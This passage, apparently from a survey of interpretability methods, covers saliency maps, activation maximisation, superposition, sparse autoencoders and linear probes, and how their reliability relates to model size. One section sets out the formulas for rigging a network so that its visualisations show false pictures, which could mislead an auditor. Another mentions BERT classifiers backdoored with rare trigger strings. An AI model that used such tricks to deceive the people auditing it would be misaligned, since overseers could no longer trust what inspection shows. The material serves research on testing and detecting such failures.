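Suppose two neurons, a and b, depend on the same two pixels. Both neurons have their minimum activation of 0 when the two pixels are black and their maximum of 1 when both are white, so activation maximisation produces the same picture for each. But if only the left pixel is white, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. The picture shows which way to change each pixel to raise the activation, but not how much each one matters.

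The result holds for functions that are monotonic, convex or made up of linear pieces, and for linear functions of two or more inputs. Only constant functions and linear functions of a single input are fully predictable from their extremes. Other functions are partly predictable if the user knows that the activation can change by at most L per unit of distance. Any input closer to the maximum than the neuron's activation range divided by 2L must then produce an activation in the upper half of that range. This covers fewer inputs as L grows, and a large L leaves only those that closely resemble the picture.

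As with saliency maps, this limits what a user can be certain of but does not prove that any particular picture misleads. Researchers also rarely rely on a single picture. The theorem covers only the two extremes, so it does not apply to a varied collection of pictures like the one Olah and colleagues made for the dog-fur neuron. Still, their first picture of that neuron had suggested the wrong description, which is the kind of mistake the theorem allows for. Geirhos and colleagues, who also deliberately built networks whose pictures mislead, recommend using the method to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

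The theorem does not depend on the number of parameters, and the example above has only four weights. Both impossibility results already hold in full for small networks, so growth cannot make them worse. If there is a mathematical reason why large models in particular are hard to interpret, it must be something other than these results, and the main candidate is superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

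*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the hypothesis with networks small enough to inspect completely. Their input is a list of n feature values, most of them zero. The network has to squeeze the list into a layer of m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then recover it. Every feature i has a direction wᵢ in the layer, and the layer holds the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The network reads feature i back by taking the dot product of wᵢ and h, adding a learned constant and applying ReLU. Training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce the squared error. A layer of m numbers can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more than m features, some of their directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up part of another, which is called interference.

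The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of three features in two dimensions. Place the directions at 120 degrees to each other, with length one:

w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−½, √3/2)

w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two is −0.5. With the learned constants at zero and every active feature at strength 1, reading the features back gives these results:

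| Active features | The layer, h | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it is recovered perfectly, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and leave the layer as it would be if none were active, so no method that reads the layer could tell the two cases apart.

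*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same arrangement with colours. If the three features are the amounts of red, green and blue, a dark red and a medium salmon map to the same point. But if at most two of the three are present at once, each point corresponds to only one colour.

This is why it matters that features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Suppose each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Sharing two dimensions then causes errors on only the 0.03% of inputs where two or more features are active together. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third causes an error on the 1% of inputs where the third is active. The squared error from sharing is about 65 times smaller. If each feature were active half the time, dropping one would be slightly better than sharing.

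This arrangement makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The first number in the layer equals f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, so it depends on all three features. The input that makes it as negative as possible contains features 2 and 3 together, which may be unrelated. With thousands of features per layer, the input that maximises a neuron would typically combine many unrelated features.

Concept vectors work better, because a classifier trained on examples of feature 1 can find the direction w₁ even though no neuron matches it. But TCAV also measures how the output changes when the activations move along the concept vector. A step of length 1 along w₁ raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 and lowers the readings of features 2 and 3 by 0.5 each. When features 2 and 3 are inactive, ReLU removes the change in their readings. When either is active, the drop in its reading may change the class score, and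 TCAV will count that change as an effect of feature 1.

A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition, however. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles don't interfere with each other, but both will show up in both neurons if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. They also describe small networks that had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but still mixed features because the random starting weights had put several on the same neuron. Cammarata's case against superposition in vision networks is based on retrained networks. Some concepts also span several dimensions or follow a curve, so no single direction can represent them.

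### The sparse autoencoder as a remedy

If the superposition hypothesis is right, every activation vector h is a sum of a few feature directions. In a real network, nobody knows the directions or which of them are active. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to estimate both from a large collection of activation vectors.

Good reconstruction cannot be the only goal, because infinitely many lists of feature values reconstruct h perfectly in the example above. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves h unchanged. Following the hypothesis, we would choose the list with the fewest active features. But the number of active features changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the usual substitute is the sum of the feature values. The dark red has values (⅓, 0, 0), which sum to ⅓, and the salmon has values (1, ⅔, ⅔), which sum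 to 2⅓, so minimising the sum selects the dark red.

Searching for the best list separately for each activation vector would be slow, so an SAE learns a shortcut. An encoder computes the feature values in one step, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises the average, over many activation vectors, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of W_d are the learned directions, and training keeps their length at one. Otherwise, the SAE could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions.

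The penalty makes the SAE underestimate every feature and lose the weakest ones completely, because the loss for a single active feature with true strength t is smallest at a value of t − λ/2. It may also lead the SAE to merge features that often occur together. Two features at right angles, each with strength 1, add 2 to the sum if they have separate entries, but only √2 (about 1.4) if one entry represents their combination. An SAE with room for it may therefore learn "brown dog" alongside "brown" and "dog", even if the network only has the latter two.

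A low loss therefore does not prove that the SAE has found the network's own features. Shi and colleagues report that, in mathematical analyses, simplified SAEs recover the true features only if those features are extremely sparse. They also cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A dictionary large enough for a big model also takes a lot of compute.

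### Whether superposition grows or shrinks with width

One can measure superposition by how much features overlap or by the number of features per neuron. As a layer gets wider, one measure can rise while the other falls.

For overlap there is an exact lower limit, the Welch bound. If n directions of length one share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

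For three directions in two dimensions the bound is 0.5, so the arrangement at 120 degrees is the best possible. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m, which is 0.1 for a layer of 100 numbers and 0.01 for a layer of 10,000. Adding more features then barely changes it. With twice as many features as dimensions, the bound is already about 70% of what it would be with infinitely many. So a wide layer can hold far more features than a narrow one and still keep them further apart.

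The number of features active at the same time matters more. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied when a readout with ReLU can identify exactly which features are active, assuming the feature directions are well spread. In a layer of width d with n features, the readout works for every combination of up to roughly √d active features. If the active features are a random selection, it almost always works for up to roughly d / log n. With a width of 10,000 and a million features, these limits are about 100 and 700 active features, ignoring constant factors.

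Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, think larger language models perform better partly because overlap falls. In their version of the toy model, when nearly all features are represented, the squared overlaps and the error both shrink in proportion to 1/m. They also examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction, and the squared overlaps between the directions for different tokens in the final matrix fell roughly as 1/m.

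This is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about the inner layers, where interpretability researchers mostly work. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as one feature. Widening a model does not in itself enlarge its vocabulary, so the number of features per dimension was bound to fall. The result does not show whether wider models use the extra room in their inner layers to store more features.

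In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) let training determine how many features the toy model stored. They used 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the model's width. Narrow models stored only some of the features, although all were equally important. As the width grew, the number of stored features per dimension rose, peaked at about the width where the model had room for all 10,000, and then fell.

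Guo and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Leaving out a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, while storing it causes interference, which falls as the layer gets wider. Storing every feature becomes worthwhile at a width of about E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. With their values, that width is 265, up to a constant factor.

This resembles Olah's valley, with more sharing at first and less later, although Guo and colleagues were not studying interpretability. The sharing declines only because the toy model runs out of features to add, whereas text may contain an almost unlimited number of increasingly rare features. When Guo and colleagues made some features rarer than others, the models needed more width to store them all, and the rarest came last. A language model might therefore still be adding features faster than neurons at every size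 trained so far. Growth would then make its individual neurons more mixed, which would hurt activation maximisation on single neurons, but it would also make the directions of its features easier to tell apart, which would help concept vectors.

A model's parameter count does not determine how many features share a neuron. Suppose one transformer is twice as wide as another but has a quarter of the layers. The two have about the same number of parameters, so by the usual scaling laws they should perform about equally well. But the wider one has only half as many neurons, so if both learned the same features, it would have to fit twice as many into each neuron. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) uses a similar comparison to argue that two popular assumptions cannot both be true: that superposition fully explains how networks represent features, and that equally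 good models trained on the same data learn identical features.

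## Tests of saliency maps and activation maximisation where the right answer is known

The theorems about saliency maps and activation maximisation concern the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier to explain. To test this, researchers need a network they already know something about. They can scramble a network to erase what it has learned, plant a word that determines its answers, or build a neuron whose behaviour they have chosen.

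### Scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it must change when that learning is destroyed. In their first test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They randomised their largest network, Inception v3, which has about 25 million parameters, in 17 stages.

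The second test used a new network, trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing how pictures relate to labels. The networks in this test were small and were trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

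| Method | How it works | Result of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradient of the class score for each pixel | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient at the last convolutional layer | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Plain gradient, but with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
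| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | A gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value or its distance from the baseline | Signs scrambled, but the outline remained |

The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the scores are shown with their signs. With signs, the pixel ranking was almost uncorrelated with the original once the top layers were randomised. The bird in the photograph was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation when the signs were dropped. Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from a black baseline, so black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, and a white digit on a black background keeps its shape in the map.

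Convolution also produces outlines in saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive output. Within an even patch of colour this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

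*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests with eight methods. On images, every method that left the gradients unmodified reacted to the scrambling. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the tests themselves, showing that maps of pure noise score highly because each new map is completely different from the last. The tests therefore favour methods with noisy gradients. They may also penalise a good method when the scrambling barely affects the model's output, since a good map should then stay much the same.

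*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of scrambling tests depend on the pictures used. If a photograph contains only one object, an outline of that object looks right for any network. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name each. The maps highlighted the object the network was trained to name, and both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. So passing a scrambling test is weak evidence for a method, and a method that fails may still be useful on some tasks. The finding that people can't judge a map by its looks still holds.

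### Planted words

In a language model, the gradient for a token is a vector with one entry for each number in the token's embedding. To turn it into a single score, one can take the vector's length (the gradient norm), average its entries, or multiply it by the embedding (gradient × input). *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient × input and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspects the classifier of relying on famous names could not use these conflicting scores to check.

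To see which methods to believe, Bastings and colleagues planted the answer:

1. They invented tokens that did not occur in the data and inserted them into copies of real texts.
2. They gave each copy the label that the planted tokens dictated. Under the simplest rule, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". Under a second rule, such a token counted only if a further token was also present. Under a third, two tokens decided the label by their order.
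3. They trained a classifier on the original texts and the copies together.
4. They checked that it got nearly 100% of new planted texts right, while a classifier trained only on the originals got 50%. The planted tokens therefore had to be the cause.
5. They counted how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top.

They did this for each combination of three rules and three datasets, giving nine tests. The table gives the results for BERT, a 2018 transformer whose common version has about 110 million parameters. LIME masks random sets of tokens and fits a weighted sum to the changes in the output.

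| Method | Share of planted tokens found, lowest to highest of nine tests |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.87–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 maskings | 0.59–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of mask tokens | 0.47–0.99 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of padding tokens | 0.14–0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.29–0.59 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 |
| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.34–0.46 |

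The gradient norm and the average start from the same gradient, but positive and negative entries cancel out in the average. For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline could determine whether the method found most of the planted tokens or missed most of them.

The methods ranked differently on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Gradient × input found every planted token under the one-token rule. Under the two-token rules it found 35% to 92% of them, while the gradient norm found only about half. A method's results on one architecture are therefore a poor guide to its results on another, even when the task and the planted words are the same.

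A saliency method can score perfectly in these tests without showing how the tokens it highlights work together. For BERT, the gradient norm ranked both tokens of an ordered pair highest, but it could not show that their order mattered. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, which contain information about how one token's effect depends on another. But it still gives each token a single score, so the reader does not see which tokens acted together.

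Gradients can also help find maliciously planted words. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes BERT classifiers trained to change their answer whenever a rare string such as "cf" or "tq" appears. A score combining attention and gradients clearly distinguished the string from the ordinary words around it.

### A decisive example in the prompt

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested saliency methods on much larger models, using prompts in which one example was known to be decisive. Nine of the ten examples in each prompt fitted two rules. For instance, "aa → aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. The tenth, such as "vvv → vvvvv", fitted only one rule. A saliency method succeeded if it scored this decisive example among the top two, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

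Ye and colleagues used five tasks of this kind and a simple lookup task, with 360 questions each. The six models had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the tasks, then kept only the questions it answered correctly.

Erasing one example at a time and measuring the effect on the answer generally worked best, followed by the gradient norm. Integrated gradients did worst of the gradient methods on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because prompts partway along the path from the baseline may no longer pose the same task. For Gemma 2 2B, a baseline of zeros worked better than one of padding tokens, and models of this type have no mask token to use instead. Attention weights generally failed, and no method did well on three of the tasks.

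Erasure scored 58% on a task where the answer was either the letter in a certain position or the odd one out. It should have been perfect, since the questions were supposed to be unanswerable without the decisive example. But models have default rules, and when Ye and colleagues removed that example, Gemma 2 2B chose by position almost every time. Position was the right rule for half the questions, so erasing the example changed nothing there. Perfect results on the other half and random guesses on this half would give a score of 60%. It isn't clear that the model used the example at all when position was the right rule, which makes the "right answer" for those questions less certain.

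Model size also varied in this test. Gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model which example was most informative worked better, especially in two of the tasks. Ye and colleagues present this as a tendency and did not test its cause. Larger models might, for example, have stronger default rules, in which case a low score for the decisive example would be correct. Prompt length does not seem to be the problem for the gradient methods. With 50 or 100 examples instead of 10, they held up or improved on Gemma 2 2B, even though a random guess was less likely to be right. Asking the model worked less well as the number of examples grew.

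### Deleting parts of the input

Planting a cause takes training or an artificial prompt, so many recent studies delete parts of an ordinary prompt instead. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does this in two tests, on models from GPT-2 Large to one with 32 billion parameters. The first blanks out the highest-scoring tokens, which should sharply lower the probability of the model's answer if the scores are accurate. The second blanks out all the other tokens, which should have little effect on that probability.

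The right answer is not known in these tests, and their results are open to objection. Deleting or masking many tokens produces a prompt unlike anything the model has seen in training, so the gaps themselves may affect its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this objection, and also objects to gradients because they measure the effect of tiny changes, and removing a word is not a tiny change. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) avoids the gaps by replacing the highlighted tokens with others that keep the text fluent.

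Some tests keep each token of the prompt with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can then look better just because it gives every token a high score, which leaves more of the prompt in place. A model may also not need the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that deleting parts of the prompt had a limited effect with every method it tried, because models can write plausible text from memory.

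*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that methods that do well on automatic tests often miss the words people mark as evidence. Those words would justify the answer, but the model may have used others. People's marks therefore can't establish which words the model used, a problem that tests with planted words avoid.

Subject to these reservations, deletion-style tests support the finding from planted tests that attention is a poor guide. *Noiser* (2025) compared methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In one set of results, two attention-based methods averaged slightly below zero, while SHAP and three gradient-based methods averaged between 0.48 and 0.59.

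*Noiser*, however, reports a different effect of model size than Ye and colleagues did. Gradient × input scored 0.52 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.03 on Gemma 2 9B, the same two Gemma models that Ye and colleagues used. It also scored higher on the larger of two Qwen models, and scored lower on the larger model only in the Llama family. Whether size makes attribution worse therefore seems to depend on the task and the measure, and neither study provides a trend that could be extended to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

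*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) measures how attribution scores change across models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but does not test whether the scores are right. The scores for the instructions in the prompt were zero or above in the smallest model and clearly negative in the larger ones. The paper takes this to mean that larger models pay more attention to what the task requires. The scores support that conclusion only if the method works equally well at all three sizes.

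### Answers of many tokens

Most of the tests above concern a single token or label. For a longer answer, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and explains the total. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens explained, so a 500-token answer still takes a lot of compute.

Long answers also contain intermediate steps. Suppose a model reads a price in the prompt, writes down a subtotal and then gives a total. A direct saliency map for the total may highlight the subtotal and miss the price. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces attribution back through the tokens the model has written to the prompt. These graphs connect tokens, unlike the graphs of internal features that some laboratories use. On two question-answering datasets and two models with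 8 billion parameters, this method beat the direct one in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The comparisons were deletion-style tests, so the objections to those tests apply.

An attention-based method takes less computation. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) finds the passages that support an answer about a long document in a single forward pass, without gradients. It took 2.2 seconds per question, compared with 15.7 seconds for prompting the same model to name its sources. On text, it found more of the relevant material than prompted GPT models did, but also included more that was only loosely related. This may be enough for a user who wants to check an answer, but showing what caused the answer requires evidence that the model used those passages.

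### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

In activation maximisation, a test needs a neuron whose behaviour the researchers know. Geirhos and colleagues built such neurons into GoogLeNet. They started with a neuron F that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to doughnuts. Then they trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from activation maximisation. This is easy, because the search starts from noise and its images never look like photographs. With a large constant k, they connected the parts as follows:

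B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A behaves like the feather neuron. During activation maximisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and the search produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every neuron in the last layer, and they could also make the search produce a picture of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

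A second trick needs no classifier. Images from activation maximisation usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues therefore added a term that is zero for every activation that photographs produce and dominates at higher activations. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, they made all 512 neurons of a layer show nearly the same picture without changing the accuracy.

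Few people would tamper with a network like this, although a company could do so to mislead an auditor. So Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. They used activation maximisation to make a picture for a class's output neuron, then measured which neurons in earlier layers the picture activated. If the picture for the cat class shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. But through the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for the cat picture as to those for photographs of other classes, such as flowers or pizza. The similarity to the cat picture rose only in the last third.

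This shows that the picture excites the neuron by an unusual route, which undermines using such pictures to explain how the network gets from the pixels of a photograph to its answer. The picture may still depict the right thing, since a drawing of a cat might also activate different early neurons from those a photograph activates and still be recognisable.

### Searching for text that excites a neuron

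With text, the first problem is finding an input at all, since gradient ascent on the embeddings does not lead to real tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore searched among real tokens and used the gradient only to suggest swaps. Each position in the prompt can be written as a list with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this list estimates what each possible swap would do. The search goes like this:

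1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. For every position, use the gradient to pick the 512 most promising replacements.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token swapped for one of these replacements.
4. Run all the copies through the model, keep the best and repeat, 300 times in total.

Left alone, the search produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore maximised

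f(t) − λH(t)

where f(t) is the activation for the prompt t, and H(t) is the average surprise per token, measured by the probability a language model gives it. Since nobody knows in advance how much fluency a given neuron requires, they kept a winner for each of eight values of λ.

The trade-off is easy to see when the target is the model's output. Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, continue with "dog", without using the word in the prompt. The prompt "Animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" gave "dog" a lead of about 1 logit over the next most likely token. A nearly unreadable string beginning with "canine" raised the lead to 4.6 logits, but its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is, was about 200 times that of the first prompt.

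The search worked well on a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases such as "for example". It showed that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates the neuron, and that combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate it more strongly than either phrase alone. Such strings are rare in real text. The neuron also responded, though more weakly, to many unrelated prompts. Across 60 runs from different starting points, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran the search once could easily miss the pattern. For another neuron, in layer 3, Thompson and colleagues could not work out the meaning even from the prompts that activated it most strongly.

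Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, investigated why the search gets stuck, using 486 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B for which they already had the real texts that activate each feature most. The token swaps that the gradient ranked highest were hardly more likely to help than the other suggested swaps, although they included more of the large improvements. This is understandable, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a swap replaces the whole token.

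Their own method starts from text the model considers likely, keeps several groups of prompts separate, and alternates between using the gradient and the model's predictions to propose swaps. It reached a higher activation than Thompson and colleagues' method for 79% of the features.

Cardoso and colleagues also questioned whether fluency helps. Three raters judged how clearly the prompts showed the pattern of each of 60 features. A fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, while prompts with higher activations tended to be rated clearer. This need not contradict Thompson and colleagues, who worked with ordinary neurons and arbitrary directions. An autoencoder feature is more likely to have a single meaning, so even gibberish may contain the one word that matters. The raters had also already seen an explanation of each feature and its top examples, so it is unclear whether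 they could have discovered the patterns they recognised in gibberish.

Other searches use a second model to write more natural text. *ContextBench* (2025) tests versions in which a language model suggests variations or fills in the words around the most important tokens. Using a second model has the same drawback here as using an image generator to search for pictures.

### Top examples that depend on the dataset

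One can avoid the search by finding the real sentences that activate a neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with about 625,000 sentences from four collections. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing meaning for the neuron.

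Neuron 221 was not unusual. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or randomly selected. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. For random directions in the same layer, both found a pattern in 82% of the sets, so the neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them.

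This last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the "neurons" were the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence. These correspond to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the study provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. Some directions were consistently related to certain words. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as activation increased for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but only 1.9% showed this pattern in all four collections.

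*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that studying neurons that promote a particular next token, using examples from a varied collection of text, may avoid the illusion. It adds that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations come from only one kind of text.

### Which of these failures come from size

Some saliency maps change little when a network's weights are scrambled, and some images made by activation maximisation are processed along unusual paths through the network. Both problems occur in image classifiers with at most about 25 million parameters, so large size did not create them, though large models may have them too.

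Three of the problems come from text: searching among tokens is difficult, there is no natural baseline, and explaining a long answer one token at a time takes a lot of work. It is less clear whether the illusion in BERT also comes from text. It was found in a text model, but it depends on narrow datasets, and a researcher with only one kind of photograph could be misled in the same way.

The only evidence that failures worsen with size is the tendency Ye and colleagues saw in gradient-based attribution, and *Noiser* found the opposite in two of three model families. There is even less evidence for activation maximisation on text. Thompson and colleagues studied neurons in a model with 12 billion parameters, and Cardoso and colleagues studied autoencoder features in one with 2 billion. Neither team compared models of different sizes, and in a comparison between the two studies, the difference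 between neurons and autoencoder features could easily outweigh any effect of size.

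## Tests of concept vectors by prediction and steering

Concept vectors have changed the least of the three methods in the move to language models. Researchers keep TCAV's concept vector but usually drop its final score, which requires a class. They then test whether the concept can be read from the activations, whether the model uses that information, and whether shifting the activations along the vector changes the output. These tests can give different results, even for the same vector in the same model.

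### Probes, differences of means and steering vectors

Let h be a vector of activations, usually the residual stream at one token and one layer. A linear probe estimates the probability that the concept is present:

p(h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, and w then plays the part of TCAV's concept vector. For a quantity such as a latitude or a date, y, the probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

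Σ (y − w · h)² + λ‖w‖²

A simpler way to get a direction needs no training. One subtracts the average activation over the other examples, μ⁻, from the average over examples of the concept, μ⁺:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the two directions can differ. Suppose a layer has two numbers. A true statement adds (1, 0) to them and a false one subtracts it. The statement's formality, f, adds f × (0.6, 0.8), where f lies between −2 and 2 and is unrelated to truth. The difference of means then points along (1, 0), the direction of truth. But a classifier does better with the direction (0.8, −0.6), because formality has no effect along it. A step of length one in that direction raises truth by 1.25 but also lowers formality by 0.75, so it is worse than a step along (1, 0) for changing truth alone.

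Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. TCAV measured how fast the output starts to change as α rises from zero. In steering, researchers set α to a nonzero value and read what the model writes. They can also train v directly, by adjusting it until the model produces the wanted responses.

### Readout in larger models

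In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names and headlines through three Llama 2 models and trained probes to predict the location of each place, or the date when each person died, each work came out or each headline appeared. The table gives R², the share of the variation in location or date that the probe explains on new examples.

| What the probe predicts | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
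|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probes were more accurate on larger models in every row, and adding a hidden layer to the probes helped little. The improvement with size may only reflect that larger models store the locations of more places. The biggest relative gain was for New York, whose schools and bridges are the most obscure items. Training data probably matters too, since Pythia models did much worse than Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

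A probe can also create a map that the model itself lacks. If a model has a separate direction for each country, the probe can add these directions, weighting each by the country's latitude, and the sum will look like a representation of latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. Their error measure runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 0.5 for a random one. For the largest model, the error on world places was 0.07 normally and 0.16 for countries the probe had not seen. Larger models did little better on this stricter test. From the smallest model to the largest, the errors were 0.17, 0.16 and 0.16 for unseen countries, and 0.19 in all three for unseen US states. Predictions for unseen decades and years did improve with model size.

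Marks and Tegmark came closer to testing abstraction, because they chose simple statements whose truth the models had very probably learned. They used the same three Llama 2 sizes. In the smallest model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the middle one, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the largest, a common direction separated true from false statements for both comparisons. In the two larger models, probes trained on these comparisons also correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words. Olah's limited-capacity explanation predicts these results, although they come from three models in one family.

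Some probes in the same study failed on new data. In an early layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was reversed when the statements contained "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a probe may detect close association, as between Beijing and China, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. Training on statements together with their negations helped. They also trained probes on nonfactual text to distinguish likely endings from unlikely ones. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, so the truth probes had picked up something more than plausibility.

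The largest study of readout against size is recent. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The six tasks included recognising false statements, harmful requests and instructions hidden in documents. Many public datasets were too easy, since the words alone gave the label away, so Wu and Wei built pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. They measured how often a probe ranks a random negative example above a random positive one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With a million labels, this error on true and false statements fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest, close to the curve

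E(N) = 0.15 × N^−0.22

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size removes about 14% of the error. The reduction ranged from 7% to 24% across the families, and curves of the same form fitted the other tasks. With fewer labels, D, the error is approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

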